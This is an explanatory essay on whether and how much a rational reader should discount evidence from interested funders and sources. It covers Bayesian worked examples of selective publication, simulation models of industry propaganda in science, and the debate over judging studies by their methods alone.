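# Whether rational agents should discount evidence from interested funders and sources

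## What it means to discount a source

People who want to know whether a drug works, or whether a social media platform harms its users, often have to rely on studies that the product's maker ran or paid for. The maker stands to gain or lose depending on what readers conclude. An *interested source* is any person or organization with such a stake, whether it produces, funds or only passes on the evidence. To *discount* such a source is to give its reports less weight than they would deserve if they were drawn at random from all existing results. Philosophers, economists and statisticians disagree about when a rational reader should do this, and by how much.

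The American tobacco industry is the standard example. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, recount how the heads of six cigarette companies agreed in December 1953, after press reports had linked smoking to cancer, to use scientific research to counter the evidence. The committee they set up in 1954 looked for, funded and publicised research that made the link seem doubtful. That year it sent a pamphlet stressing favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. Independent scientists had produced some of those findings in good faith, but a doctor who read the pamphlet still had reason to wonder why the committee had chosen them from all the findings that existed.

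### Credence and the strength of evidence

Saying how much less weight a report deserves requires a measure of weight, and the usual one comes from probability theory. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1: someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences convert into odds, which are the credence that a claim is true divided by the credence that it is false. A credence of 0.5 is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and 0.75 is the same as 3 to 1. When evidence comes in, Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, gives the new odds:

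new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises credence in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with a medical test. The likelihood ratio of a positive test is the share of sick patients who test positive, divided by the share of healthy patients who do.

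Suppose a study of a new drug has a 0.8 probability of a favourable result if the drug works and a 0.3 probability if it does not. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. A reader who starts with a credence of 0.5 that the drug works moves from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 2.67 to 1, a credence of about 0.73. A sceptic who starts at 0.1 moves to about 0.23. They still disagree about the drug, but they agree on the likelihood ratio. Discounting the study changes that ratio without changing either reader's starting credence.

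### Fabrication, biased methods and selective reporting

The crudest thing an interested source can do is fabricate data. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), a theoretical paper about senders who can hide evidence, notes that outright falsification is less common than hiding or delaying results and usually draws harsher penalties.

A source can also bias a study that it carries out honestly, by choosing a design likely to give the answer it wants. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from technology companies. When researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, measured the platform's benefits to well-being, they counted as significant any result that chance alone would produce less than one time in ten. Collaborative studies of the platform's possible harms around the 2020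 US election used a stricter standard, which corrects for testing many outcomes at once. Those studies found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, which was not significant under the stricter standard but would have been under the well-being standard. Either standard is defensible, but using the lenient one for benefits and the strict one for harms is hard to defend.

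Selective reporting means passing on some genuine results and withholding others depending on what they show. Dai and colleagues mention two drug cases. Merck delayed the release of trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and according to legal filings, GSK concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could induce suicidal thoughts in teenagers. A company can also withhold evidence that an intervention failed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a paper by Facebook employees reporting that hate speech fell after the platform banned several key accounts. They know of no paper from the company about a failed intervention, and they doubt that the published intervention was its first attempt.

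Weatherall and colleagues distinguish two versions of the practice. In *biased production*, the source runs or funds its own studies and publishes the ones that suit it. In *selective sharing*, the source circulates only the favourable findings of independent scientists, as the tobacco committee did in its pamphlet. O'Connor and Weatherall point out in *Modeling How False Beliefs Spread* that selective sharing costs less. It is also often more effective in computer models of communities that share evidence.

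Selection can start before any study exists. Holman and Bruner argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) that industry funding can bias a whole research community without corrupting anyone in it. The funder gives money to scientists who already favour methods likely to produce welcome results. The money helps them publish more, which shifts the balance of the literature. O'Connor and Weatherall observe that these scientists can truthfully say they would have done the same research without the grant.

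Selective reporting is the hardest of these practices for a reader to detect. An auditor can expose fabricated data and a referee can criticise a design, but reading a sound study carefully does not reveal the unpublished ones. Reading many published studies together does not always help either. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) describes a form of selection in which researchers report the results that look likely to come from large true effects. In its leading example, a third of the reported results come from effects that actually run in the opposite direction, yet the published test statistics have exactly the distribution they would have if every effect were positive and everyone had reported honestly. To allow for selection, a reader therefore has to go beyond the published numbers and use what they know about the source.

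### A result and a report of it

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the AI theorist and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives an accessible account of how to discount a source. He imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but may leave things out. The arguer mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. Each such remark looks like valid evidence, but if there are enough signs to choose from, a listener who simply adds up the remarks will end up believing whatever the arguer wants.

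Yudkowsky's solution starts with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had chosen those three flips beforehand and would have reported them however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker was reporting every head and no tails, the same true report implies that the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

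The listener has therefore learned both that the fourth flip came up heads and that a speaker who follows a certain procedure said so. Similarly, a study's reader learns that this source showed them this result, which differs from the result itself whenever the source chose what to show. Standard theory already requires readers to account for this difference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the rule for revising credences applies to a piece of evidence only if it is all the evidence the person has just received. Someone who knows that a sponsor picked a study, but revises on the study's result alone, has left out part of the evidence.

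In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern show that revising on a reported fact alone gives the right answer if and only if the report was equally likely in every state of the world compatible with it. They conclude that this condition holds rather rarely. They illustrate the problem with a puzzle about three prisoners, A, B and C, two of whom will be executed. A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer says "C". Taken alone, the fact that C will die seems to lower A's chance of execution from 2/3 to 1/2. But if A knows that the jailer names B whenever he truthfully can, the answer "C" means that B will live and A will certainly die.

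*Face-value updating* is revising one's credence as if a reported result were a random draw from all results, ignoring why anyone reported it. Economists use other names for it. Dai and colleagues use "naive belief" for what a reader would believe if they assumed the sender had disclosed every experiment. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a "selection-naive" reader, who processes the displayed evidence carefully and errs only in having no model of how the advocates selected it. A correct reader would also account for the probabilities of disclosure and withholding.

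### Five studies, one publication

The drug example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.3, but the sponsor ran five independent studies. Its policy is to publish one favourable study if it has any, and nothing otherwise. The reader knows the policy and sees one favourable study.

The likelihood ratio now has to compare the probability of *publication* if the drug works with the probability if it does not. If the drug works, the sponsor has nothing to publish only when all five studies fail, which has probability 0.2⁵, or 0.0003, so the probability of publication is 0.9997. If the drug does not work, all five fail with probability 0.7⁵, or 0.168, so the probability of publication is 0.832. The ratio is 0.9997/0.832, about 1.20. A reader who began at 0.5 should end at 0.55, while a reader who takes the report at face value ends at 0.73. The discount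 is the drop in the likelihood ratio from 2.67 to 1.20. On a logarithmic scale, where the strengths of separate pieces of evidence add up, the report has lost more than four-fifths of its strength.

Grünwald and Halpern's condition explains why the evidence lost strength. Suppose the sponsor chooses at random among its favourable studies and publishes the third. If all five studies were favourable, the sponsor had a one in five chance of publishing that one, but if only the third was favourable, it was certain to publish it. The report is therefore more likely if the other four failed. If the reader had seen all five results, a single success would have given a likelihood ratio of about 0.018 and a credence below 0.02, while five successes would have given a ratio of about 135 and a credence of 0.99.

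If the sponsor publishes nothing, a reader who knows that it ran five studies can infer that all of them failed. The likelihood ratio is 0.0003/0.168, so the reader's credence that the drug works falls from 0.5 to about 0.002, an extreme case of silence counting as evidence. Before anything appears, the reader expects to reach 0.55 with probability 0.92 and 0.002 with probability 0.08, which averages out at the 0.5 they started from. If a reader instead takes published results at face value and overlooks silence, their credence will average 0.71, and if the drug is useless, the sponsor can still raise it to 0.73 in 83 cases out of 100.

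The size of the discount depends on how many chances the sponsor had:

| Studies the sponsor ran | Likelihood ratio of one published favourable study | Credence, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.51 |

In the first row, the sponsor ran one study and would have buried it had the result been unfavourable. When it publishes, its report provides exactly as much evidence as one from a scrupulous sponsor. A motive to hide results doesn't weaken a favourable report unless there are other results to hide. The discount is also zero if the sponsor ran five studies but decided in advance which one it would publish, whatever the result.

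Usually the reader does not know how many studies the sponsor ran. Suppose they think one and five are equally likely, and that the number does not depend on whether the drug works. A publication then has probability 0.90 if the drug works and 0.57 if it does not, which gives a ratio of 1.59 and a credence of 0.61 that the drug works. The ratio is lower than the simple average of the ratios for one study and for five, because a sponsor that ran five is more likely to have something to publish.

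The antidepressant vilazodone is a real case close to the invented one. Companies that seek approval for a drug in the United States must report the results of all their pre-approval trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so its files show which trials went unpublished. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found seven vilazodone trials in those files. Journals had published the two positive trials but not the five negative ones. The drug's advantage over placebo, on a standard scale, was 0.28 in the journal articles and 0.16 in the FDA's data, although the gap nearly vanished when the researchers counted only the doses that the agency had clearly approved. For the two newest drugs in the same sample, journals had published every trial, including the failures, in a form that agreed with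 the FDA's verdict. A reader who discounted the published results for those drugs as much as those for vilazodone would have been mistaken.

*Calibrated discounting* sets the discount by how much selection was likely in the case at hand, while *blanket distrust* gives everything from interested sources either no weight or one fixed low weight. Yudkowsky warns against using filtering as an excuse to throw out any argument one dislikes. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.20 is weak, but it still supports the claim and should get some weight.

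The calculation also doesn't imply that anyone lied. In the five-study example, the published study took place, its data are genuine, and its authors may not know that the other four exist. The reader has only recalculated how strongly the report supports the claim, given how the sponsor chose it. People who accept every step can still disagree about the inputs, especially how many studies there were and what the sponsor would have done with unfavorable ones.

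A reader could respond to that one favourable study in five ways. They can take the result at face value and move to 0.73. They can judge the study by its methods alone and ignore who paid for it. They can work out what this sponsor would have shown them if the drug worked and if it did not, then use that to interpret both the study and any missing evidence. They can base their trust in the sponsor on how its earlier claims turned out. Or they can give the study no weight because of its source and stay at 0.5.

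## Models in which everyone takes shared results at face value

The reader who takes a sponsor's one favourable study at face value, and moves from 0.5 to 0.73, is common in the computer simulations that some philosophers of science use. These simulations represent a scientific community, add somebody with an interest in the outcome, and track what people come to believe. They bear on discounting because their builders often call the readers rational. Weatherall and colleagues write in their abstract that the tobacco industry's methods can be extremely effective even when policymakers "rationally update on all evidence available to them". If that is right, reasoning well gives no protection against an interested source. But the claim depends on the assumption that policymakers take the results they receive at face value.

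### Two treatments, a community of scientists and a propagandist

The model is based on one that the economists Bala and Goyal published in 1998 and that the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied to science. Scientists choose between two actions, like doctors choosing between treatments. Treatment A is old, and everyone knows that it works half the time. Treatment B is new, and the doctors don't know whether it works a little more often than A or a little less, say 55% or 45% of the time. In the simulations, B is always the better treatment.

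Each scientist starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, those with a credence above 0.5 try B on a fixed number of patients, say ten, and count the successes. The rest stay with A and learn nothing new from their own patients, since everyone already knows how well A works. Scientists share their results with linked colleagues, and everyone updates their credence by Bayes' rule. With the success rates above, each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.55/0.45, about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. The simulation stops when every scientist is more than 99% confident in B, or when all of them are below 0.5, so nobody tests B any more.

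Weatherall and colleagues add policymakers and a propagandist. Policymakers have credences but run no tests. Each one listens to a fixed number of scientists and starts out sceptical, with a random credence between 0 and 0.5. The propagandist wants policymakers to prefer A. It sees every scientist's results and, in each round, shows every policymaker only the tests of B that had more failures than successes. All of these results are genuine, and the propagandist does not interfere with the scientists.

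### How genuine results mislead

In one set of runs, 20 scientists were arranged in a ring, and each shared results with two neighbours. Each scientist tested B on ten patients a round, and B's true success rate was 0.55. The modellers recorded what policymakers believed once all the scientists had become nearly certain that B was better. The policymakers lagged slightly behind the scientists when there was no propagandist, but became convinced that A was better when there was one. The propagandist had less effect when policymakers listened to a larger share of the scientists.

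The propagandist can only pass on bad tests if some occur, so policymakers benefit when they are rarer. Weatherall and colleagues give a formula for how often they occur. If B works 55% of the time and each test has ten patients, 26% of tests go badly. This falls to 5% if B works 70% of the time. With B still at 55%, it falls to 13% for tests of 100 patients and below 0.1% for tests of 1,000. In the simulations too, as the difference between the treatments grew or the tests became larger, policymakers ended up with the true belief despite the propagandist.

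Adding scientists to the community, however, often made things worse. A policymaker who has time to listen to only a few scientists gains nothing from the extra ones, but they give the propagandist more bad tests to choose from.

The length of the scientific debate matters too, and the direction of its effect depends on who is winning. The modellers approximate an average policymaker's progress from one round to the next as

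new credence = *Y*ₚ × *Y*ₛ × old credence

where *Y*ₛ is the pull of the scientists, always above 1, and *Y*ₚ the pull of the propagandist, always below 1. If the product is below 1, every further round of debate moves policymakers towards the false belief, and they do better when the scientists settle the matter quickly. Zollman had found that scientists themselves often do better in loosely connected communities, which take longer to agree and so are less likely to settle on the wrong answer. With a propagandist at work, the slow debate that helps scientists can harm the public.

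In a second version, on biased production, the propagandist ignores the scientists' results, runs its own tests of B and publishes the ones in which B does badly. Extra scientists now always help the policymakers, because the propagandist no longer uses their results. A bigger research budget helps the propagandist, and for any given budget it does best by splitting the money into the smallest possible studies.

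An example with 50 patients, which is not in the paper, shows why. If B works 55% of the time, about 27 or 28 of the patients will do well, and the full data favour B by nearly 3 to 1. If a propagandist calls each patient a separate study and publishes only the 22 or 23 failures, a reader who takes them at face value ends up at roughly 90 to 1 against B. If the patients are instead split into five studies of ten, only one or two studies are worth publishing, and these move the same reader to about 2 to 1 against B. With a single study of all 50 patients, about 80% of the time, the propagandist has nothing to publish.

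Small studies by honest scientists do similar damage when there is a propagandist. The modellers gave the community 100 patients per round and divided them among increasing numbers of scientists. Without a propagandist, the division made no difference to how well policymakers did, but with one, they did worse as the studies got smaller. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies rather than many small ones. This advice doesn't depend on how sophisticated the readers are.

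### The assumption and its defence

Policymakers in the model update on a result without considering its source, so a failed ten-patient test lowers their credence in B by the same amount whether they hear of it from the scientist who ran it or the propagandist who selected it. If they hear of it from both, they count it twice. The modellers defend this double counting as realistic because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. They also ran the simulations without it, which weakened the propagandist, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists, but did not change the overall pattern.

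The policymakers take the results they see at face value. The paper's abstract calls them "rational", which is fair if they didn't know about the propagandist but would not be if they knew the results had been selected.

One reason to model readers who take reports at face value is to isolate a single cause of error. In *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023) simulated readers who learn from journalists about something like the severity of hurricane seasons. The readers fit a bell curve to 1,000 reports, treating them as representative. When journalists reported everything, the readers' beliefs closely matched the facts, so any error under selective reporting had to come from the selection. When journalists covered only seasons far from what readers considered normal, readers could come to think that hurricane seasons varied much more than they do.

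Smoking was part of the culture, and tobacco companies donated to politicians, so a historian can't easily tell how much of the delay in regulation came from the industry's use of science. A simulation can also isolate that effect by leaving out culture and donations. Weatherall and colleagues present their simulation as realistic enough to show a process that could have happened, and they rely on the historical record for evidence that the industry used these methods.

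Another reason for the face-value assumption is that real readers are limited. O'Connor and Weatherall call the agents in this family of models "myopic Bayesians" with a kind of bounded rationality. "Myopic" here means only that the agents always choose the action that currently looks best and never try the other one just to learn about it. Trusting a selected sample is a separate limitation. In the same chapter, they also say that formal models let researchers ask how even ideal agents come to believe falsehoods. The face-value assumption fits the description of agents as boundedly rational better than the description of them as ideal.

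Readers may also be unable to tell who the propagandist is. Weatherall and colleagues point out that propagandists present themselves as credentialed scientists, which some of them are.

Mohseni and colleagues concede that the readers in their model never notice when the reports could hardly have come from a bell curve. If journalists skip every ordinary season, for example, the data have no values in the middle. Mohseni and colleagues suspect that their model may understate the harm, since a more flexible learner would fit the distorted reports more closely. That would be true of a learner who still thought the reports were representative, but one who realised that the missing values had been filtered out could begin to correct for this.

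Weatherall and colleagues also allow that policymakers might adjust their updating rule to account for exaggerated or filtered evidence, a suggestion they credit to David Manheim. They warn that some adjustments that seem reasonable turn out badly. In simulations that two of them ran earlier, agents who distrusted evidence from people they disagreed with split into permanently opposed camps. They leave the question of which adjustments help, and when, to later work.

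### What an informed reader would conclude

The single-round calculation below shows how much depends on the assumption. It uses the set-up and formula from Weatherall and colleagues, but the calculation itself is not theirs.

Twenty scientists each test B on ten patients. A test has fewer than five successes with probability 0.262 if B works 55% of the time, and 0.504 if B works 45% of the time. Suppose five of the twenty tests have fewer than five successes, which is about the number to expect if B is the better treatment. The propagandist passes on only those five.

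A reader who takes them at face value multiplies the odds by 0.262/0.504 five times, and ends up at about 27 to 1 against B. Now take a reader who knows that the propagandist passes on every bad test, and knows that there were twenty tests in all. This reader can infer that the other fifteen had five or more successes, which has probability 0.738 per test if B is better and 0.496 if it is worse. The likelihood ratio is

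(0.262/0.504)⁵ × (0.738/0.496)¹⁵ ≈ 15

so the same five tests now favour B by about 15 to 1. From a starting credence of 0.5, the face-value reader falls to 0.04 and the informed reader rises to 0.94. Using the exact number of successes in each test makes little difference. If three of the five had four successes and two had three, the face-value odds are 17 to 1 against B and the informed odds 24 to 1 in its favour.

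The informed reader can now learn from the propagandist. If B were the worse treatment, the propagandist should have had about ten bad tests to share, but had only five. With twenty tests in all, seven or fewer bad ones would be evidence for B.

The conclusion depends heavily on the total, however:

| Tests of B in all | Likelihood ratio for B of a report of five bad tests | Credence that B is better, starting from 0.5 |
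|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 800 | 0.999 |

The report counts against B if there were thirteen tests or fewer, and in favour of B if there were fourteen or more. A reader who thinks that ten and twenty tests are equally likely, whichever treatment is better, gets a likelihood ratio of 1.04 and learns almost nothing. Someone who assumes ten tests when there were twenty discounts too little, and still ends up at nearly 4 to 1 against the better treatment. If there were only ten tests, the report counts against B, but someone who assumes thirty becomes almost certain that B is better.

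Knowing how many tests were run doesn't help a reader who doesn't know how the propagandist selects which ones to report. Suppose the pamphlet has room for only five tests, and the propagandist fills it with bad ones whenever there are enough. A reader who sees five bad tests out of twenty can then infer little about the other fifteen. The probability that at least five tests go badly is 0.63 if B is better and 0.99 if it is worse, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.63, and a credence of 0.5 that B is better falls to 0.39.

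The policymakers in the simulation would have trouble getting these facts. Only scientists who currently favour B test it, so the total changes from round to round, and a policymaker who listens to two or three scientists doesn't see it. The doctors who received the tobacco committee's pamphlet were probably even worse off, since they had no list of the studies the committee had picked from.

### Better reasoners who still ignore the source

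*Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (Schöppl, 2025) examines whether industry influence still does harm when scientists handle more complicated evidence. The simulations use NormAN (normative argument exchange across networks), a framework developed by Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023). Each simulated world contains a hypothesis, such as that a patient has lung cancer, and a limited set of facts that bear on it, such as whether the patient smokes, has an abnormal X-ray or is short of breath. The agents know how these depend on one another. They find out facts, pass them on truthfully, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

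Schöppl added two kinds of industry-influenced agent. *Obfuscating* agents investigate the questions whose answers are likely to be least informative on their own, and share what they find. In the cancer example, they would ask whether the patient had recently visited Asia, which is relevant to tuberculosis but isn't evidence about cancer until other facts are known. *Misleading* agents investigate widely but share only facts that happen to support the wrong conclusion. For example, if a patient with lung cancer is not short of breath, they report that.

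The main simulations had 30 agents with about two contacts each, nine facts to discover, and industry influence on a quarter of the agents. Schöppl measured error as the distance between the agents' beliefs and the belief that all nine facts together would justify. In communities without industry influence, error started at about a third and had largely vanished after 60 or 70 steps. Misleading agents roughly doubled error between steps 10 and 50, even though about a fifth of the runs had no misleading facts for them to spread. Obfuscating agents did less damage, but from about step 10 they raised both error and disagreement, and neither had quite fallen back by step 100. These averages include the industry-influenced agents' own beliefs, so they don't separately measure the harm to everyone else.

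In one run, the hypothesis was true and all nine facts together would have justified a credence of about 0.89, but two of the facts pointed the other way. The industry agents misled the community by sharing only those two. Because the other agents were still slowly uncovering the rest, the whole community became confident for a while that the hypothesis was false.

The harm fades because the number of facts is finite. Even a misleading agent shares true facts, and once people have all nine, repeating them makes no difference. In the model of Weatherall and colleagues, every round produces new bad tests, so the propagandist never runs out. Schöppl therefore treats the results of the nine-fact model as a best case and considers real industry influence likely to do more harm.

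The agents evaluate each fact perfectly, but they can't draw conclusions from who passed it on. In the version Assaad and colleagues describe, agents have an accurate model of the world, but the researchers leave models of other agents for future extensions. An agent learns that the patient isn't short of breath without learning that its source repeats only misleading facts.

That omission matters a good deal here. Schöppl's misleading agents choose facts that mislead, so they argue against a true hypothesis and for a false one. An agent who could recognise them and knew this rule could hear a single fact from them and believe the opposite of what it suggested. It is harder to infer the truth from what real companies share, because they usually promote the same conclusion whether or not it is true.

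### Readers who know about the selection

A few later models do give readers some of this knowledge. The most complete case is in economics, where *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) describes a sender who has several true anecdotes and passes exactly one to a receiver, who then chooses an action. Each anecdote equals the true state of the world plus some random error. Both sides want the action to fit the facts, but the sender would like it shifted slightly in one direction, as a politician might want investors to be a little more optimistic than the economy warrants. The receiver knows how far the sender's preferences differ from its own, how many anecdotes the sender had, and how the errors are distributed.

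Under these conditions the sender tends to choose an extreme anecdote and the receiver corrects for it. The receiver isn't misled on average, but even a perfectly calibrated discount doesn't restore the precision lost through the sender's selection. Where extreme errors are common, an extreme anecdote is a poor guide to the truth even after the correction, and the sender very probably had a much more representative one. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a receiver can then be better off with a like-minded source who knows a single anecdote than with an expert who knows a great many but wants something different.

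Their receiver has been told everything that mattered in the twenty-scientist calculation, including the total. *Misinformation and higher-order evidence* (Ball, Koliousis and colleagues, 2024) gives its agents less information. In a version of the Bala and Goyal model with 64 agents, everyone knows what share of the community reports unreliably, but not who the unreliable ones are. "Gullible" agents believe every report anyway. "Aligned" agents give each report only as much confidence as the share of reliable reporters warrants.

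When three-quarters of the community reported the reverse of what they had seen, gullible communities that reached agreement were right 1.8% of the time and aligned ones 93.8%. With no unreliable agents, the figure was 97.8%. Aligned communities were usually slower. When three-quarters of the agents gave random reports, the median aligned community that found the truth needed 1,315 rounds, against 847 for the gullible. These agents face false reports rather than a selection of true ones, and they apply the same discount to honest and dishonest colleagues. Still, the comparison shows how much a result of this kind can depend on what the modeller lets the agents do with what they know.

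Two other models give less optimistic results. In *Learning from Viral Information* (2022), people try to share the items they believe to be correct, and readers allow for this filtering. Even after seeing a large amount of information, and with no propagandist involved, readers can still settle permanently on a misleading picture. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) concerns fully Bayesian agents who start from the same beliefs but are unsure how noisy their communication is. They can't distinguish this noise from differences in the underlying evidence, and can end up disagreeing permanently. The reader who was unsure whether there had been ten tests or twenty had a similar problem, because one report fitted two quite different situations.

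The simulations of Weatherall and colleagues and of Schöppl therefore support a narrower claim than the phrase about rational policymakers suggests. They show that readers can end up with a false belief even when the scientists are honest, the results are genuine and the readers apply Bayes' rule correctly to each result. They don't show that a reader who takes the selection into account would be misled, because they include no such reader, and in the twenty-scientist case that reader would draw the opposite conclusion from the same five tests. The difficulty for a rational reader is getting the information needed to correct for the selection, namely the source's rule and the number of results it had to choose from. A reader who has to guess at these may learn almost nothing from the report, or correct by the wrong amount.

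## The case for judging the study and ignoring the funder

Some scientists and editors would avoid this guesswork by ignoring the source. They think a study's design, data and analysis determine how much weight it deserves, and that someone who has examined all three learns nothing more from finding out who paid for it.

### Guilt by association

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman gave this view its best-known slogan in the title of his paper *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science* (1993). The title refers to the McCarthy era, when Americans lost their jobs because of whom they knew, without anyone showing that they had done wrong. Rothman worried that disclosing a corporate tie can unfairly taint a solid study. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, took up his point and compared it to a courtroom rule that excludes evidence likely to prejudice a jury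 more than inform it.

In 2005 JAMA, a leading American medical journal, began to require academic statisticians to analyse the data from industry-sponsored studies. In *Extra scrutiny for industry funded trials*, Rothman and Evans (2005) asked readers to imagine a journal that imposed extra requirements on authors from outside western Europe and North America, on the grounds that fraud and sloppy work were more common there. They thought such a policy would be unfair even if that were true. Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010) found that JAMA published fewer industry-funded studies after its change (*JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement*).

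The comparison is a good argument about how a journal should treat its authors. It doesn't show that a funder's name carries no information, since Rothman and Evans allow that the premise about foreign authors might be true. A patient deciding whether to take a drug has no duty to treat all companies alike.

JAMA's editors had cited cases of industry misconduct. In *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies* (2006), Rothman and Evans asked which of these cases were the fault of the company's statistician and which an academic statistician would have prevented. They added that academics have their own biases and seldom face the scrutiny that regulators give to companies.

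Jeffrey Drazen, then editor-in-chief of the New England Journal of Medicine, defended a similar position in a 2012 editorial called "Believe the Data", after an experiment in which doctors trusted trials less if a drug company had paid for them. Drazen wanted doctors to judge a trial by its design, how well the researchers gathered and analysed the data, and how fairly they reported the results. He thought doctors owed this to the patients who had taken risks to produce the data. The medical ethicist Howard Brody (2012), in *NEJM: Overly Defensive, or Just Naive?*, replied that respect for patients has nothing to do with whether a company distorted its findings. Drazen made a better point, quoted in the trade blog post *Physicians' Healthy Skepticism About Pharma-Funded Research*, that publicly funded researchers also have something to gain, because studies that change practice bring promotion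 and recognition.

The bluntest statement of this view comes from chemical safety, where manufacturers produce most of the research. Conrad and Becker (2010), in *Enhancing Credibility of Chemical Safety Studies*, say that counting industry funding against a study is "antithetical to science". Becker works for the American Chemistry Council, which represents the manufacturers. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, by Holman and Bruner, cites Conrad and Becker for the idea that scientists assess facts without regard to the personal qualities of whoever reports them. It also quotes industry researchers who find distrust of their work "completely irrational", because they trained at the same universities and laboratories as their academic colleagues.

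This view draws on an old rule of logic, that an argument's validity doesn't depend on why anyone put it forward. Logicians class an attack on the arguer's motives as a fallacy, the circumstantial *ad hominem*. A correct proof is still correct if a tobacco company publishes it. But the rule covers only what a reader can check. Readers of a study usually have to trust the researchers about how many trials they ran and what else they measured, and a motive to mislead is relevant to whether they should. The view is therefore strongest when its holders ask for enough disclosure that readers don't have to rely on the sponsor's word.

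### What it takes to make the funder irrelevant

In probability theory, one fact *screens off* another if knowing it makes the other irrelevant to whatever is in question. For funding, the condition is

P(report | claim, record, funder) = P(report | claim, record)

Suppose readers have the full record of how a report came about. If also knowing who paid doesn't change the probability of getting that report, either when the claim is true or when it is false, then the likelihood ratio is the same for every funder. Readers who start with the same credence in the claim should then end with the same credence, whoever paid.

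Suppose the sponsor in the five-study example publishes all five results, and three are favourable. The likelihood ratio is (0.8/0.3)³ × (0.2/0.7)², about 1.55, which takes a reader from 0.5 to 0.61. The same five results from a health ministry would justify the same update. If the ministry published one favourable study and hid the rest, it would get the same discount as the company. The discount is therefore for selective publication, and the funder's name is only a clue to whether that happened.

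Readers need an extensive record to judge a study without considering who funded it. The record has to include the protocol, the plan researchers write before seeing any data, so that readers can tell a planned analysis from one chosen for its result. It also has to list every study the sponsor ran and every outcome the researchers measured, with its results. Even for a single outcome, analysts can get different answers depending on their methods. In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, the medical statistician Jonathan Sterne (2013) notes that they can adjust for other variables or not, use a patient's final score or the change in score, and report everyone or a subgroup. Finally, the record has to show what the researchers compared the product with and what they could have used instead.

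The record should also include a sponsor's in-house experiments. A sponsor that knows from private tests how its drug behaves can choose the study's dose and comparison accordingly. The published design then depends partly on facts that only the sponsor has seen, so it still matters who chose it.

Sterne's main example is a trial, published in 2000, that compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen. The trial showed clearly that Vioxx did less harm to the gut, but also that heart attacks were five times as common with Vioxx. The trial report suggested that naproxen protects the heart, which readers couldn't rule out because the trial had no placebo group. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Sterne suspects that Merck's interests influenced the choice of naproxen, but he also says that anyone could see the danger in the published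 results.

This case supports ignoring the funder more than it might seem to. A reader who discounted the whole trial because Merck had paid for it would have doubted the benefit to the gut, which was real, and had less confidence in the excess of heart attacks, a finding Merck did not want. It would have been better to ask how naproxen affected the comparison.

Conrad and Becker offer ten criteria for judging a study, most of which would put more information on record or limit the sponsor's control over it. They want researchers to register studies in advance and release their data and methods, and they want sponsors to guarantee a right to publish without their approval. But when they wrote, toxicology had no established registry, so readers in the field could not find out which studies had gone unreported. They also depart from their principle in one place, where they would throw out any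 study whose lead researcher earned more for a particular result, even if its methods were sound.

In *Conrad and Becker's "10 Criteria" Fall Short of Addressing Conflicts of Interest* (2011), Sutton, Woodruff and colleagues objected that nobody had shown that scoring studies on these criteria would reduce the bias that comes with industry money. They wanted reviewers to treat funding explicitly as a possible source of bias, but not to exclude industry studies. In *Chemical Safety Studies* (2011), Conrad and Becker answered that somebody has paid for every study. They said they had told readers to treat funding as a prompt for applying the criteria, never to ignore it.

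### When part of the record is missing

Screening off fails when something relevant is hidden and the funder's identity helps a reader guess what it is. Suppose a company and a public agency each publish one favourable study of the same quality. The reader can't see how many studies either ran, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the company ran five and published a favourable one, and a 10% chance that the agency did. Otherwise, each ran only one. The company's report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.59, which would raise the reader's probability for the claim from 0.5 to 0.61. The agency's has a ratio of 2.32, which would raise it from 0.5 to 0.70. If a registry shows that each ran only one study, either report alone would raise it from 0.5 to 0.73, so it no longer matters who paid.

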